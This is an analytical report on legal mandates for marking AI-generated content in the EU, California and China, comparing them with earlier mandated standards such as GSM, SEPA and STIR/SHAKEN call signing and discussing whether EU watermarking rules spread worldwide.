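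The Code gives deployers guidance on where to put labels and how to word them, and offers an optional EU icon in three variants. In terms of the four shares that make up coverage, it affects the marks that providers apply and how likely those marks are to survive. It also makes marks easier to read, but it does not require anyone to read them, including social networks when users upload pictures.

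The Code's legal weight is limited. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, codes of this kind don't grant a presumption of conformity, the status under which a regulator must treat a company as compliant unless the regulator can show otherwise. Signing still has practical value because the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate and promised to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to it. A company that doesn't sign has to prove by other means that its marks meet Article 50, and some large companies have chosen not to sign.

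The amended Article 50(7) also lets the Commission adopt common rules that bind everybody if it finds a code inadequate. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so a poor result could presumably lead to such rules later.

### Why EU law leaves platforms a choice

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers what large platforms do with users' posts. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, such as harm to elections or public health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Article 35 lists eleven measures that a platform's response "may include". The last is to mark deepfakes prominently so that users can distinguish them, and to give users an easy way to flag them.

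The law lists labelling as an option, as it does other remedies, because its drafters expected a video site, an online shop and a search engine to face different risks. They left each to choose its own remedies under the Commission's supervision. The European Parliament's negotiating position of January 2022 included a separate duty for very large platforms to label deepfakes they knew about, but the final compromise turned this into an item on the list. A duty to inspect every upload would also have been hard to reconcile with Article 8, which rules out any general obligation on platforms to monitor what users post.

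The list still has some force. If a platform's own assessment found that deepfakes threatened an election and it did nothing effective, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the platform could answer that it relied on fact-checkers or demoted false posts, neither of which requires reading C2PA manifests. The Commission would have to argue the point platform by platform.

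Regulation 2026/1744 gives the AI Office authority over AI systems built into very large platforms, but it doesn't close this gap. That authority covers a social network's own image generator, but not pictures that users bring in from elsewhere.

### California binds the platforms as well

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) created the AI Transparency Act, which initially covered AI providers and has been amended every year since. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers, and moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026 to match the EU. An Assembly committee later described the result as a three-step plan in which AI tools would mark their output as fake, cameras would mark a good part of the rest as real, and platforms would show users both marks.

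Two more acts followed on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) took effect the same day and changed the provider's duties. The original law bound only providers with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the law now covers any generative system publicly accessible in the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* lists this among "various minor adjustments". That understates the change, because customers who dislike marks can no longer avoid them by moving to a small provider.

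SB 1000 also deleted the duty to offer users a visible label on their content. A provider now has two main duties. First, it must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, though the duty does not cover text. The mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, give the time of creation and a unique identifier, and show whether the system created or altered the content. It may hold this information or link to it. It must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Signed metadata alone would probably not meet that test. Second, the provider must offer a free checking tool that accepts uploads and web links. The tool may not reveal personal information in a file unless the person concerned has agreed.

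Companies that license a model from a provider have to keep the model's marking intact. If the provider knows that a licensee has broken the marking, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to report that it has repaired the system or stopped using it. The provider has no duty to look for such cases.

In a statement included in the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the professors who chaired the EU working group on marking welcomed the law and called the EU and California rules aligned. That is broadly right for providers, except on text, but California's platform rules have no EU counterpart.

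The platform duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. Their final wording comes from AB 2713, the other act of 30 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). A platform must detect provenance data in the content it distributes, show users clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated or camera-made, name the system or device, and let users inspect the details. It also must not knowingly strip the data, as far as technically feasible. For the flood picture, these duties cover the upload and the display of a label, the steps where its mark was most likely to be lost or ignored.

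The 2025 law let platforms meet the inspection duty by allowing users to download a post with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners feared this would lead to piracy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026). AB 2713 addressed this concern, so a platform that takes this option now offers the data without the picture.

Also from January 2027, sites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required marks. With the million-user threshold gone, this rule could reach a large number of small open-weight models. The word "knowingly" will matter a great deal, because a site with many thousands of models may never have tested most of them. From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders must mark what they capture by default, and their makers must give users a choice about the marking.

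The penalties are small by EU standards. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that failed to mark anything for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day, and far more if it counted every unmarked picture separately. The statute doesn't settle which count applies. The drafting history at CalMatters shows that an earlier draft of AB 2713 would have raised the figure to $5,500, but legislators dropped the increase.

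### A platform duty that depends on earlier adoption

The effect of California's platform rules depends on one clause in AB 2713, which exempts platforms from any duty over provenance data that isn't "compliant or interoperable with widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". The 2025 act applied a similar limit, added by a state Senate amendment, to some of the separate duties. AB 2713 moved the limit into one clause that covers all of them and added the words "or interoperable".

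Platforms therefore have to read a format only if an established body issued it and it is already in wide use. The Act defines neither "established" nor "widely adopted". C2PA's format is the obvious candidate, but a court would have to decide how to measure adoption, because many leading image generators write the format while only a small share of pictures online carry it.

The legislature had a reasonable motive for the clause. Without it, any company that invented a marking format could demand that every large platform build a reader for it. The clause also lets the law follow technical change without an amendment for each new version.

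Because the platforms' duty begins only once a format is widely adopted, it can't help a format reach that point. It also gives a platform that would rather not label posts a reason to want adoption to stay low.

California's timetable partly avoids this circle. Providers have had to mark content since August 2026, five months before the platform duty starts, so the provider mandate could create the wide adoption that the platform mandate needs. This works only if providers choose a format that qualifies under the platform mandate, and their own clause is looser. It requires marks that are compliant or interoperable with "widely recognized industry standards", and a standard can be widely recognised without coming from an established standards body. The SynthID watermark, for example, is one company's technology, not a standards body's specification. A provider might therefore satisfy its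 duty with a mark that platforms are free to ignore.

Some wording in the two 2026 acts eases the problem. The word "interoperable" allows a new format if existing software can read it. AB 2713 also covers data "otherwise associated with" content, which could include a manifest that a watermark points to in a provider's log. It is unclear whether a platform would have to follow that pointer.

Camera makers likewise have to meet the requirements only so far as doing so is technically feasible and compliant with widely adopted specifications. A short official list of qualifying formats, with a date for each, would remove most of this uncertainty for platforms and camera makers. But it would also bring California closer to naming a technology, whereas SB 1000's findings call for legislation that is "adaptive and technologically agnostic".

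### China binds almost every link

China's Labelling Measures have been in force since 1 September 2025, along with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard that specifies the technical details. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with three other agencies. The Measures apply to online services of any size.

Providers must add a visible or audible label, such as text on a picture, a notice at the start of a video or a spoken cue in a recording. They must also write metadata into the file that records that the content is AI-generated, names the provider and gives the content a number. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply one after explaining the user's responsibilities, but must then keep a log for at least six months.

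The standard leaves little choice in how to label content. It names the metadata field, "AIGC", and lists its entries. The characters in a picture's label must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. A video's opening label must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

The Measures require platforms to check every file that users post for this metadata. If the metadata shows that the content is AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The platform then adds its own name and a number to the metadata.

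This works even when a screenshot or a crude editing program has destroyed the mark, a case in which the other laws fail. It also raises the risk of wrong labels, because "other traces" invites platforms to use AI detectors, which perform poorly on hard cases. The graded wording at least shows viewers how sure the platform is.

Under China's labelling Measures, app stores must ask developers whether an app generates AI content and check their labelling materials. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools for doing so. The Measures leave penalties to existing laws. Cameras are the only link the Measures don't cover, so China has no counterpart to California's plan for marking real photographs.

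Other Asian countries have followed with shorter rules. India's February 2026 rules require services that create synthetic media to label it and embed metadata. They also require large social networks to collect and check users' declarations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to disclose generated content, with a grace period before fines begin. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires providers to add machine-readable marks and deployers to label deepfakes.

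### Performance mandates and design mandates

A performance mandate sets the result and leaves the technology open, while a design mandate names the technical standard. China's rules on metadata and visible labels are a design mandate. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is a performance mandate, accompanied by a more detailed voluntary code. California's law falls in between because it lists the facts a mark must convey but leaves the format to whatever standards the industry has adopted. The Indian, South Korean and Vietnamese laws name no file format, so they are closer to the EU's approach.

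The main argument for a performance mandate is that marking technology is still changing. A law that required signed metadata would have given OpenAI no reason to add its watermark. China's standard partly has this problem, since it requires metadata, the layer that uploads most often destroy, and leaves the more durable watermark optional, although its visible label partly compensates. Different media also need different methods. A technique that works for video may be useless for text, and a legislature is badly placed to predict which methods will be better in three years.

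Letting providers choose their own method also limits the damage if a government favors a weak format. If that format is mandatory, every provider has to build it, and attackers need to learn only one system. Companies that sell in several countries also have extra work, because they must write each country's format into the file.

A design mandate has an advantage over a performance mandate when platforms' ability to read a mark matters as much as the mark itself. If 20 providers each invent their own mark and ten platforms want to read them all, the platforms need to build 200 readers in total. With one common format, they need ten. Under a pure performance mandate, all 20 providers could pass every robustness test while the platforms could read almost none of the marks.

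China's rule is easier to enforce than the EU's. An inspector in China can check whether a file contains the AIGC field. An inspector in the EU has to judge whether a mark is robust "as far as this is technically feasible", given the cost and the state of the art, and a provider with good lawyers can dispute every term. Small companies may also prefer a specific instruction like China's, because they can't afford to research the state of the art.

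The AI Act tries to get the benefits of a common format by requiring providers to make their marks interoperable. A company can make its own marks robust, but interoperability depends on what other companies do, so a provider acting alone can't know which format its marks should work with. Article 50 leaves this coordination problem to the Code and industry bodies.

How much a design mandate would matter depends on the medium. Most large Western providers already write C2PA metadata into pictures, so a mandate would mostly confirm their choice. No method for marking text survives ordinary editing well, so a mandated format would probably lock in a poor one. The best case is therefore for narrow rules that fix how software finds and reads a mark but leave open how providers make it hard to remove. The Commission could set such rules using its reserve power under Article 50(7), but only after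 finding a code of practice inadequate.

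## What earlier mandated standards show

Legislators have required whole industries to adopt a shared technical standard before. European directives were very successful for mobile phones but had almost no success for satellite television. An EU regulation established a common standard for bank payments after a voluntary effort had stalled. The closest parallel to provenance marking is a US requirement, in force since 2021, that phone companies attach a cryptographic signature to calls so that the receiving company can check whether the number on the screen is genuine.

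### Two European standards from the 1980s

In the mid-1980s western Europe had at least five incompatible analogue mobile networks. A car phone bought in Germany did not work in France, and each national market was too small for cheap handsets. In June 1987 the European Communities adopted Directive 87/372/EEC, which required member states to reserve part of the 900 MHz radio band by January 1991 for a digital service built to one common specification. That specification was GSM, which Europe's telephone administrations had been working on since 1982 and had not yet finished, so nobody was using it.

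The directive bound only governments, but a few months later operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum committing them to open GSM networks on a shared timetable. They had good reasons to keep the promise. Operators needed frequencies to sell digital service, and these frequencies had to be used for GSM. A common design also made equipment cheaper and allowed customers to pay to use their phones abroad. Most countries had only one or two operators, and each needed a government licence.

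The first GSM network opened in Finland in 1991. By 2000, roughly six in ten people in the 15 EU member states had a mobile subscription, compared with about four in ten in the United States, where the regulator had let operators choose among several digital standards. This comparison overstates GSM's advantage, because American subscribers usually paid to receive calls as well as make them, which would have held back demand under any standard.

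Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, compared the spread of digital mobile service across industrialised countries. Countries with a single standard tended to launch service earlier but have higher prices, apparently because operators that sell the same technology compete less fiercely. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in Wireless Telephone Networks*, compared Europe's policy of mandating one standard with the American policy of letting several compete. Phones on rival standards can still call each other, so a common radio standard has a weaker network effect than it might seem, and the effect comes mostly from roaming and cheaper equipment. The American policy also let operators show that a rival technology, CDMA, worked, and the next generation of mobile networks, including Europe's, relied on it.

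So the GSM mandate probably sped up adoption, but with somewhat higher prices and less variety. The EU also kept the band exclusive to GSM until 2009, long after operators had stopped needing a law to make them use it.

The same legislature tried a similar approach to satellite television and failed. Directive 86/529/EEC of November 1986 required broadcasters to use MAC, a new family of transmission formats, for satellite television broadcast directly to homes. MAC was meant to give a better picture than PAL and SECAM, the formats existing sets used, and to lead to high-definition television. No household had a MAC receiver in 1986, so each would have to buy one.

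The directive covered only satellites in the frequency band reserved for direct broadcasting. In December 1988 a Luxembourg company launched the Astra satellite, which used a band meant for telecommunications and could therefore carry ordinary PAL. Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television began broadcasting from it in February 1989. Its rival, British Satellite Broadcasting, obeyed the MAC rule, had to wait for decoder chips, and opened more than a year after Sky. By November 1990 both were losing so much money that they merged, and the merged company chose PAL.

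A second directive, in 1992, required MAC for high-definition services that weren't fully digital. By then American engineers had shown that fully digital high-definition television was possible. The European Commission gave up on MAC in 1993, and a 1995 directive repealed the rule. A few channels, mainly Scandinavian, used MAC for some years, but most viewers never saw it.

The law behind GSM controlled something operators needed, whereas broadcasters could reach more viewers sooner by staying outside the scope of the MAC law. Viewers' purchases decided the outcome, and MAC offered little that they wanted to pay for.

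### Bank payments and the end date

Euro cash came into use in 2002, but a bank transfer from Munich to Madrid still used a different format from one between Munich and Hamburg. Europe's banks agreed to replace the national formats with common ones, called the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA). They introduced a common credit transfer in January 2008 and, in November 2009, a common direct debit, which lets a company collect a bill from a customer's account. They planned for a critical mass of payments to move to the new formats by the end of 2010.

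In the second half of 2010, fewer than one in ten euro-area credit transfers used the new Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) format, and almost no direct debits did. A bank that offered SEPA also had to keep its national system running, because its customers' employers and landlords still used it. The bank paid for both systems and could save money by running only one once everybody had moved. Few customers were asking for the change, since most payments stay within one country.

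Regulation (EU) No 260/2012 gave euro-area banks until 1 February 2014 to replace national payment formats with the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) format, and it required all but the smallest companies to use the new format for bulk payment files. In November 2013, about 64% of credit transfers but only about 26% of direct debits had moved. Legislators allowed six more months, and the move was practically complete by August 2014.

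This was the kind of coordination problem a temporary law can solve. The banks wanted to end up with one system but did not want to pay for two while they waited for each other. Once they had closed the national systems, they had nothing to go back to, so the single system would probably have survived a repeal of the law. Enforcement was simple because supervisors already had a list of every bank.

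### How American carriers sign phone calls

Anyone with the right software can make a false number, such as a bank's, appear on the recipient's phone. This trick, called spoofing, helps fraudsters get people to answer their automated calls (robocalls). Illegal robocalls cost the US economy an estimated $13.5 billion in 2020, according to *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms.

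The remedy is a pair of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. When a woman calls her brother, her carrier creates a short signed token that contains her number, the carrier's identity and a letter indicating how much the carrier knows about her. The carrier puts the token in the message that sets up the call, and any carriers in between pass it on. Her brother's carrier checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or flag it as spam.

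The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a later proposal, defines the letters. With an A, the carrier states that it knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. With a B, it states that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C is for calls that the carrier only let into the network, for example from abroad. A governing body sets the rules for who can sign, and 11 approved authorities issue the certificates, much as authorities on C2PA's trust list do.

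The telecom industry set up STIR/SHAKEN itself in 2018, according to the *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) from STI-GA, the scheme's governing body. The FCC's chairman pressed carriers to adopt it voluntarily, and a few of the largest had started by 2019. In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, a design mandate that names STIR/SHAKEN. Carriers had to have it running in the internet protocol (IP) parts of their networks by 30 June 2021.

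Congress also let the FCC delay the duty for carriers that would suffer undue hardship. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) gives the history. Carriers with up to 100,000 lines got until June 2023. The FCC then shortened this extension by a year for small carriers without their own facilities, because it found they were a likely source of illegal robocalls. Orders in 2022 and 2023 applied signing rules to companies that only relay calls between other carriers.

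Two hardship extensions remain, and neither matters much. Nine providers claim the one for small satellite services. The other is for carriers that can't get the credential they need to sign. The FCC found claims for it in 338 filings, about 3% of its database, but in 272 of those the company had described a different exemption, for resellers that don't control a network.

### Why almost half of calls still arrive unsigned

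In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-authentication software and counts the calls that hundreds of its client carriers receive from other carriers. The share was the highest since the series began in April 2021, and it came more than five years after the legal deadline.

The share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, while the mandate was in full force, according to TransNexus data that the FCC cites. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) puts it at 42.3%, and by July it had jumped to 54.3%. Some carriers may have been preparing for the much tighter rules that the FCC proposed in May 2026, but a change in the mix of TransNexus' clients could also explain part of the jump.

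Large carriers do much better. In the first half of 2025, 84% of traffic between seven of the biggest US providers carried a verified signature, according to TNS (2025), a company that analyses robocalls for carriers.

Most of the loss seems to come from old equipment. The signature travels only over IP, and many carriers, particularly small ones, still run or connect through older circuit-switched networks that drop it. One old link anywhere on the route removes the signature, so if nine in ten connections between carriers used IP and a call crossed three of them, about 73% of signatures would survive, even if every carrier signed every call. Congress exempted the old networks until a workable method of authenticating calls on them became available, and set no end date.

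Dishonest carriers may be exploiting that exemption. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects some of them of deliberately sending calls over old segments "to launder their identity". Trade and consumer groups have told the FCC that scam calls are routed this way on purpose. These are suspicions, and TransNexus sells products that would benefit from stricter rules. Software that picks the cheapest route could have the same effect without any intent to deceive.

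Engineers have designed ways around the gap. In one, the caller's carrier posts the token on an internet server while the call travels over old equipment, and the receiving carrier looks up the token. C2PA's manifest repositories use the same idea. Another method sends the information through the old network alongside the call, but it requires an agreement between every pair of directly connected carriers. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to either convert to IP or adopt such a method by a fixed date. The proposal was still pending more than a year later.

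The closest thing to an end date for the old network is another proposal, under which the FCC would release established local carriers from certain interconnection duties by 31 December 2028. Cost is the main obstacle to the conversion. According to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*, rural carriers support it but object to paying a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers benefit.

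### Whether a signed call can be trusted

When the FCC asked how well STIR/SHAKEN was working, eight respondents pointed to old network segments and five to improper A signatures, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. The improper signatures may be the more serious problem, because they can make a fake call look genuine, which a missing signature doesn't do.

The letters are somewhat informative. In August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of the A calls that TransNexus counted, 7.8% of C calls and 3.2% of all calls. An A call was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. But A calls are a third of all traffic, so about one robocall in six had an A.

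A robocall with an A may be correctly signed, since a nuisance caller may have the right to use its number. Calls from numbers the caller had no right to use are better evidence of false signing. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which no carrier can honestly have verified. Some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers to 57%. Parties to the FCC's rulemaking submitted both sets of figures and have reasons to stress the problem, but the FCC accepted the general finding.

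In the best-known case, from early 2024, a carrier called Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had taken its customer's word that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

Some false signatures have innocent causes. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which can't tell whether the numbers belong to the business. It may also buy service from a reseller, so the carrier that signs its calls has never dealt with it. Other carriers would rather not know whether their signatures are false. Numeracle, a caller identity company, told the FCC that carriers earn money from the volume of their traffic, regardless of its integrity.

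ZipDX, a telecoms company that has long campaigned on robocalls, traced 80% of the illegal calls it analysed to 25 carriers. Removing those carriers from the network should therefore help a good deal, yet in August 2026 the ten most prolific signers of robocalls were still giving an A to 71% of their calls. The FCC's 2026 proposal would make carriers vet the companies whose calls they accept and apply set tests before giving an A. It would also ban avoidable routing over old networks and make carriers block most unsigned calls that reach them over IP.

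Even a correctly signed call may look the same as an unsigned one to the person who answers. Carriers must check the signature, but they can choose whether to show the result on the phone.

### Conditions for a successful mandate

Five conditions account fairly well for the different results. The table sets them beside provenance marking.

| Condition | GSM | MAC | SEPA | STIR/SHAKEN | Provenance marking |
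|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, identifiable adopters | Yes, licensed operators | No, every household needed a receiver | Yes, supervised banks | No, over 10,000 registered providers | Partly |
| End date for the old system | Partly, the new band excluded it | No | Yes, 2014 | No | For tools, not for files |
| Private benefit to adopters | Strong | Weak | Strong once all had moved | Weak | Weak for AI output |
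| Every link bound | No, but operators agreed among themselves | No | Yes | No, old networks exempt | Nearly in China, not in the EU |
| Mature technology | Not when the directive passed | No | Yes | On IP networks only | For images, not for text |
| Result | Near-universal in Europe | Abandoned | Complete | 54.8% of calls signed | |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and no single condition decided all four. GSM succeeded because operators wanted what the standard offered, even though its specification was unfinished and the directive bound no company. SEPA had a ready format and a cut-off date, which made up for the banks' reluctance to move first. The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that MAC and STIR/SHAKEN had neither a strong private benefit nor an end date. This also fits the economics of adoption, in which a law can be temporary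 only if adopters keep enough of the benefit.

AI marking looks much like call signing in who benefits. An honest signature helps the person who answers the phone, while the carrier that signs gains little. Likewise, viewers gain most from a mark on an AI picture. Signed calls fell between 2024 and 2025 even though the law was in force, so legislators should expect to keep enforcing a marking law and closing the gaps that companies find in it.

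The number of adopters is more encouraging. The FCC's database lists 10,872 voice providers, whereas a few large companies run the most popular image generators and social networks, and a regulator can monitor that few. But phone companies have to register before other carriers may accept their calls, while anyone can release an image generator without registering.

China's law binds nearly every link in the provenance chain, and California's will come close in 2027. The EU leaves platforms out, so they can drop a signature without breaking a rule about signatures, roughly as the old telephone networks could. California bans knowingly stripping provenance data, which is a stricter starting point than American phone law had for old networks.

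The technology is less of a concern for images than it was for MAC, because large providers already use signed metadata. The EU's and California's laws also allow for better technology, which the MAC directives did not do until 1992. A firm deadline can't solve the problem for text, where ordinary editing removes the marks.

The hardest condition to meet is the end date. Legislators can set one for tools, as the EU did for existing AI systems, but not for unmarked files. The FCC can propose to block unsigned calls over IP because every legitimate carrier on those networks is supposed to be able to sign them. But a social network that rejected unmarked pictures would exclude nearly every photograph ever taken. Unmarked files will therefore circulate alongside marked ones indefinitely, and a fake with its mark removed will resemble billions of authentic files.

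Provenance marking has one advantage over call signing. A carrier has to find out who its customer is and which numbers the customer may use, while OpenAI already knows that its own servers made a picture. False statements about origin should therefore be rarer, provided that certificate authorities keep dishonest signers out. The phone system's governing body was also supposed to do that, but Lingo still had a valid certificate.

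## Whether EU marking rules spread beyond the EU

STIR/SHAKEN covers calls on American networks under one regulator, but AI companies sell the same chatbots and image generators in most of the world, so a law in one large market can change what they do in others. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the law comes from the EU. It could lead companies to mark AI content in countries that have no marking law, which would help a standard reach critical mass.

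In 2026 two large American companies responded differently to the EU's duty to mark AI-generated text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, marks text worldwide, while OpenAI marks it by default only in the EU.

### Five conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. She describes two ways that EU rules spread. In the de facto effect, companies apply an EU rule to their whole business because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In the de jure effect, other legislatures copy the rule. The first can lead to the second, because an exporter that already meets the EU rule gains if its own government imposes the rule on local rivals, and so may lobby for a copy.

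Spread by company practice needs five conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | EU marking rules |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving the EU would cost a company more than complying | Met, with about 450 million people |
| Regulatory capacity | The EU can write detailed rules and punish breaches | Partly. Fines can be large, but the supervisors are new to the work |
| Strict rules | A product that satisfies the EU also satisfies most other countries | Met for text in most of the world, but California and China ask for as much or more on pictures |
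| Inelastic targets | The rule follows the customer, so moving the company is no escape | Met |
| Non-divisibility | A separate EU version is impossible, or costs more than it saves | Differs by medium and by company |

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) treats non-divisibility as a comparison between the cost of maintaining two versions of a product and what a company would lose by giving everyone the EU version. The result depends largely on how early the two versions must diverge. A rule about training data could force a company to train a second model, whereas a rule about the last step before delivery lets the two versions share almost everything.

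They expected both kinds of spread for parts of the AI Act, with company practice most likely to spread among large US firms whose systems the Act classes as high-risk. Nobody can check that prediction yet, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Almada and Radu replied in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that the Act is built like a product safety law and protects fundamental rights poorly, so its spread could work against the EU's own aims.

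Marking comes very late in production. Text watermarking happens while a finished model generates text, and software attaches metadata to an image after it is made. By Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning, companies should therefore find it easy to mark content in the EU but not elsewhere.

### Chargers and privacy rules

The EU's common charger directive of 2022 required new phones, tablets and cameras to charge through a USB-C port from 28 December 2024. Apple, which used its own Lightning port on iPhones, had opposed the directive, but it moved the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, fifteen months early. About a quarter of Apple's sales that year came from Europe, which its accounts group with India, the Middle East and Africa. Apple could have kept two designs, since it already sold American iPhones without the SIM card tray found elsewhere, but a second port would also have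 meant separate cables and accessories.

The directive probably affected when phones moved to USB-C more than whether they did. A study for the Commission found that 29% of the chargers sold with phones in the EU in 2018 already had a USB-C connector, and only 21% had Lightning. Apple had also put USB-C on laptops and some iPads. Another part of the directive, which lets buyers get a device without a charger, spread less beyond the EU, since a company can easily leave out the charger in just one region. In 2025 Apple began selling a MacBook Pro without a charger in Europe but still included one in the US.

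The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, and companies' responses varied far more. Microsoft extended its main rights, such as seeing and deleting one's data, to customers worldwide. Facebook did the opposite, announcing shortly before the law began that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to its American terms. More than 1,000 US news sites blocked European readers.

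Studies of the GDPR disagree about how far its effects spread beyond the EU. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law took effect and six months after. Sites reduced their connections to outside technology companies, including sites that the GDPR did not bind. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, read the privacy policies of several hundred US websites and found much less spillover, because many had written separate terms for Europeans. The two findings can both be right, because removing a tracker from a page removes it for every visitor unless someone builds a second page, while adding separate legal terms takes little work.

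Legislatures spread European data privacy rules further by copying them. Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws in 2023, and many of those laws were modelled on the European rules.

A company will work hard to keep an EU rule inside the EU when enough money is at stake, as Apple did with its app store. The Digital Markets Act made Apple allow rival app stores on iPhones. In March 2024 Apple did so for EU users only, and the phone's software checks both the country of the user's account and the phone's location. Users who stay outside the EU for more than 30 days can no longer update apps from those stores. Apple takes up to 30% of sales in its own store, so checking location was far cheaper than allowing rival stores everywhere.

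### What it costs to mark in one region only

To mark only EU output, a provider has to know where each request comes from. That is easy for a subscriber at home in Lisbon, but harder for a company in Ohio with staff in Lyon, a traveller, or anyone using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Many requests also reach the provider through another company's app, so the provider sees the location of that company's server instead of the user's. The AI Act can also apply to a foreign provider when people use its system's output in the EU, so text that a firm in Texas generates for a client in Paris may be covered. A provider that marks only EU output therefore takes on some legal risk each time it fails to mark output that the Act covers.

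A provider that marks content only in the EU must also test and maintain two versions of its serving software. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University commentary, notes that EU law did not oblige Anthropic to mark worldwide, and suggests the company likely did so to avoid the cost of keeping two code paths.

A provider might split to avoid losing customers outside the EU. Suppose a company has €10 billion a year in revenue there and a split would cost it €20 million a year. Splitting pays if marking would drive away more than 0.2% of that revenue. When OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, nearly 30% said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, according to a newspaper report quoted by Willison (2024). People don't always do what they say in surveys. But if the company's customers gave similar answers, and only one in a hundred of those who objected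 left, it would lose about 0.3% of that revenue, or €30 million a year, assuming they spent as much as other customers.

All companies must mark their AI-generated text in the EU, but a company that also marks it elsewhere competes with others that offer unmarked text. The Brussels effect is therefore weakest where customers notice and dislike the rule.

California's law does not cover text, but like the EU rules it requires marks on pictures. A provider that removed marks from pictures outside the EU would still need them in California, so it would save little.

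### Anthropic marks text everywhere

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method Google DeepMind published in 2024. After "the weather today was cold and", several words could come next, such as "grey" or "overcast", and a model ordinarily uses a random number to choose one. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how a text watermark is added and detected. The model draws several candidate words, scores each one with a key, and chooses between them in a knockout tournament that favours higher scores. A detector with the same key recomputes the scores and averages them over the passage. In a simplified version with two candidates and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, unmarked text would average 0.5 and marked text about 0.67. When only one word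 is acceptable, both candidates are that word and the average stays at 0.5, so code and short factual answers carry little of the watermark.

Anthropic marks output from supported models "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. That includes its apps, its programming interface and the versions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell through their clouds. Files such as pictures get C2PA metadata where the product supports it. The watermark was introduced in models released from 2 August 2026, but by early December the company listed 19 models with it, including several older ones. On six of those, it may not appear reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Ordinary users cannot switch it off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes.

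Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company applied the watermark globally because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region", and that it would keep evaluating other approaches. On this account, the worldwide scope is weaker evidence for the Brussels effect than it first appears, because Anthropic could limit the watermark to certain regions once it has a way to do so.

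### How Claude's users reacted

Anthropic disclosed the change on a help page in August, and thousands of people soon argued about it online. Nemecek and colleagues call it the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarks. They sort the objections into four claims, the last two of which contradict each other: the watermark makes the writing worse, it secretly identifies users, it is easy to remove and so useless, and it is impossible to escape.

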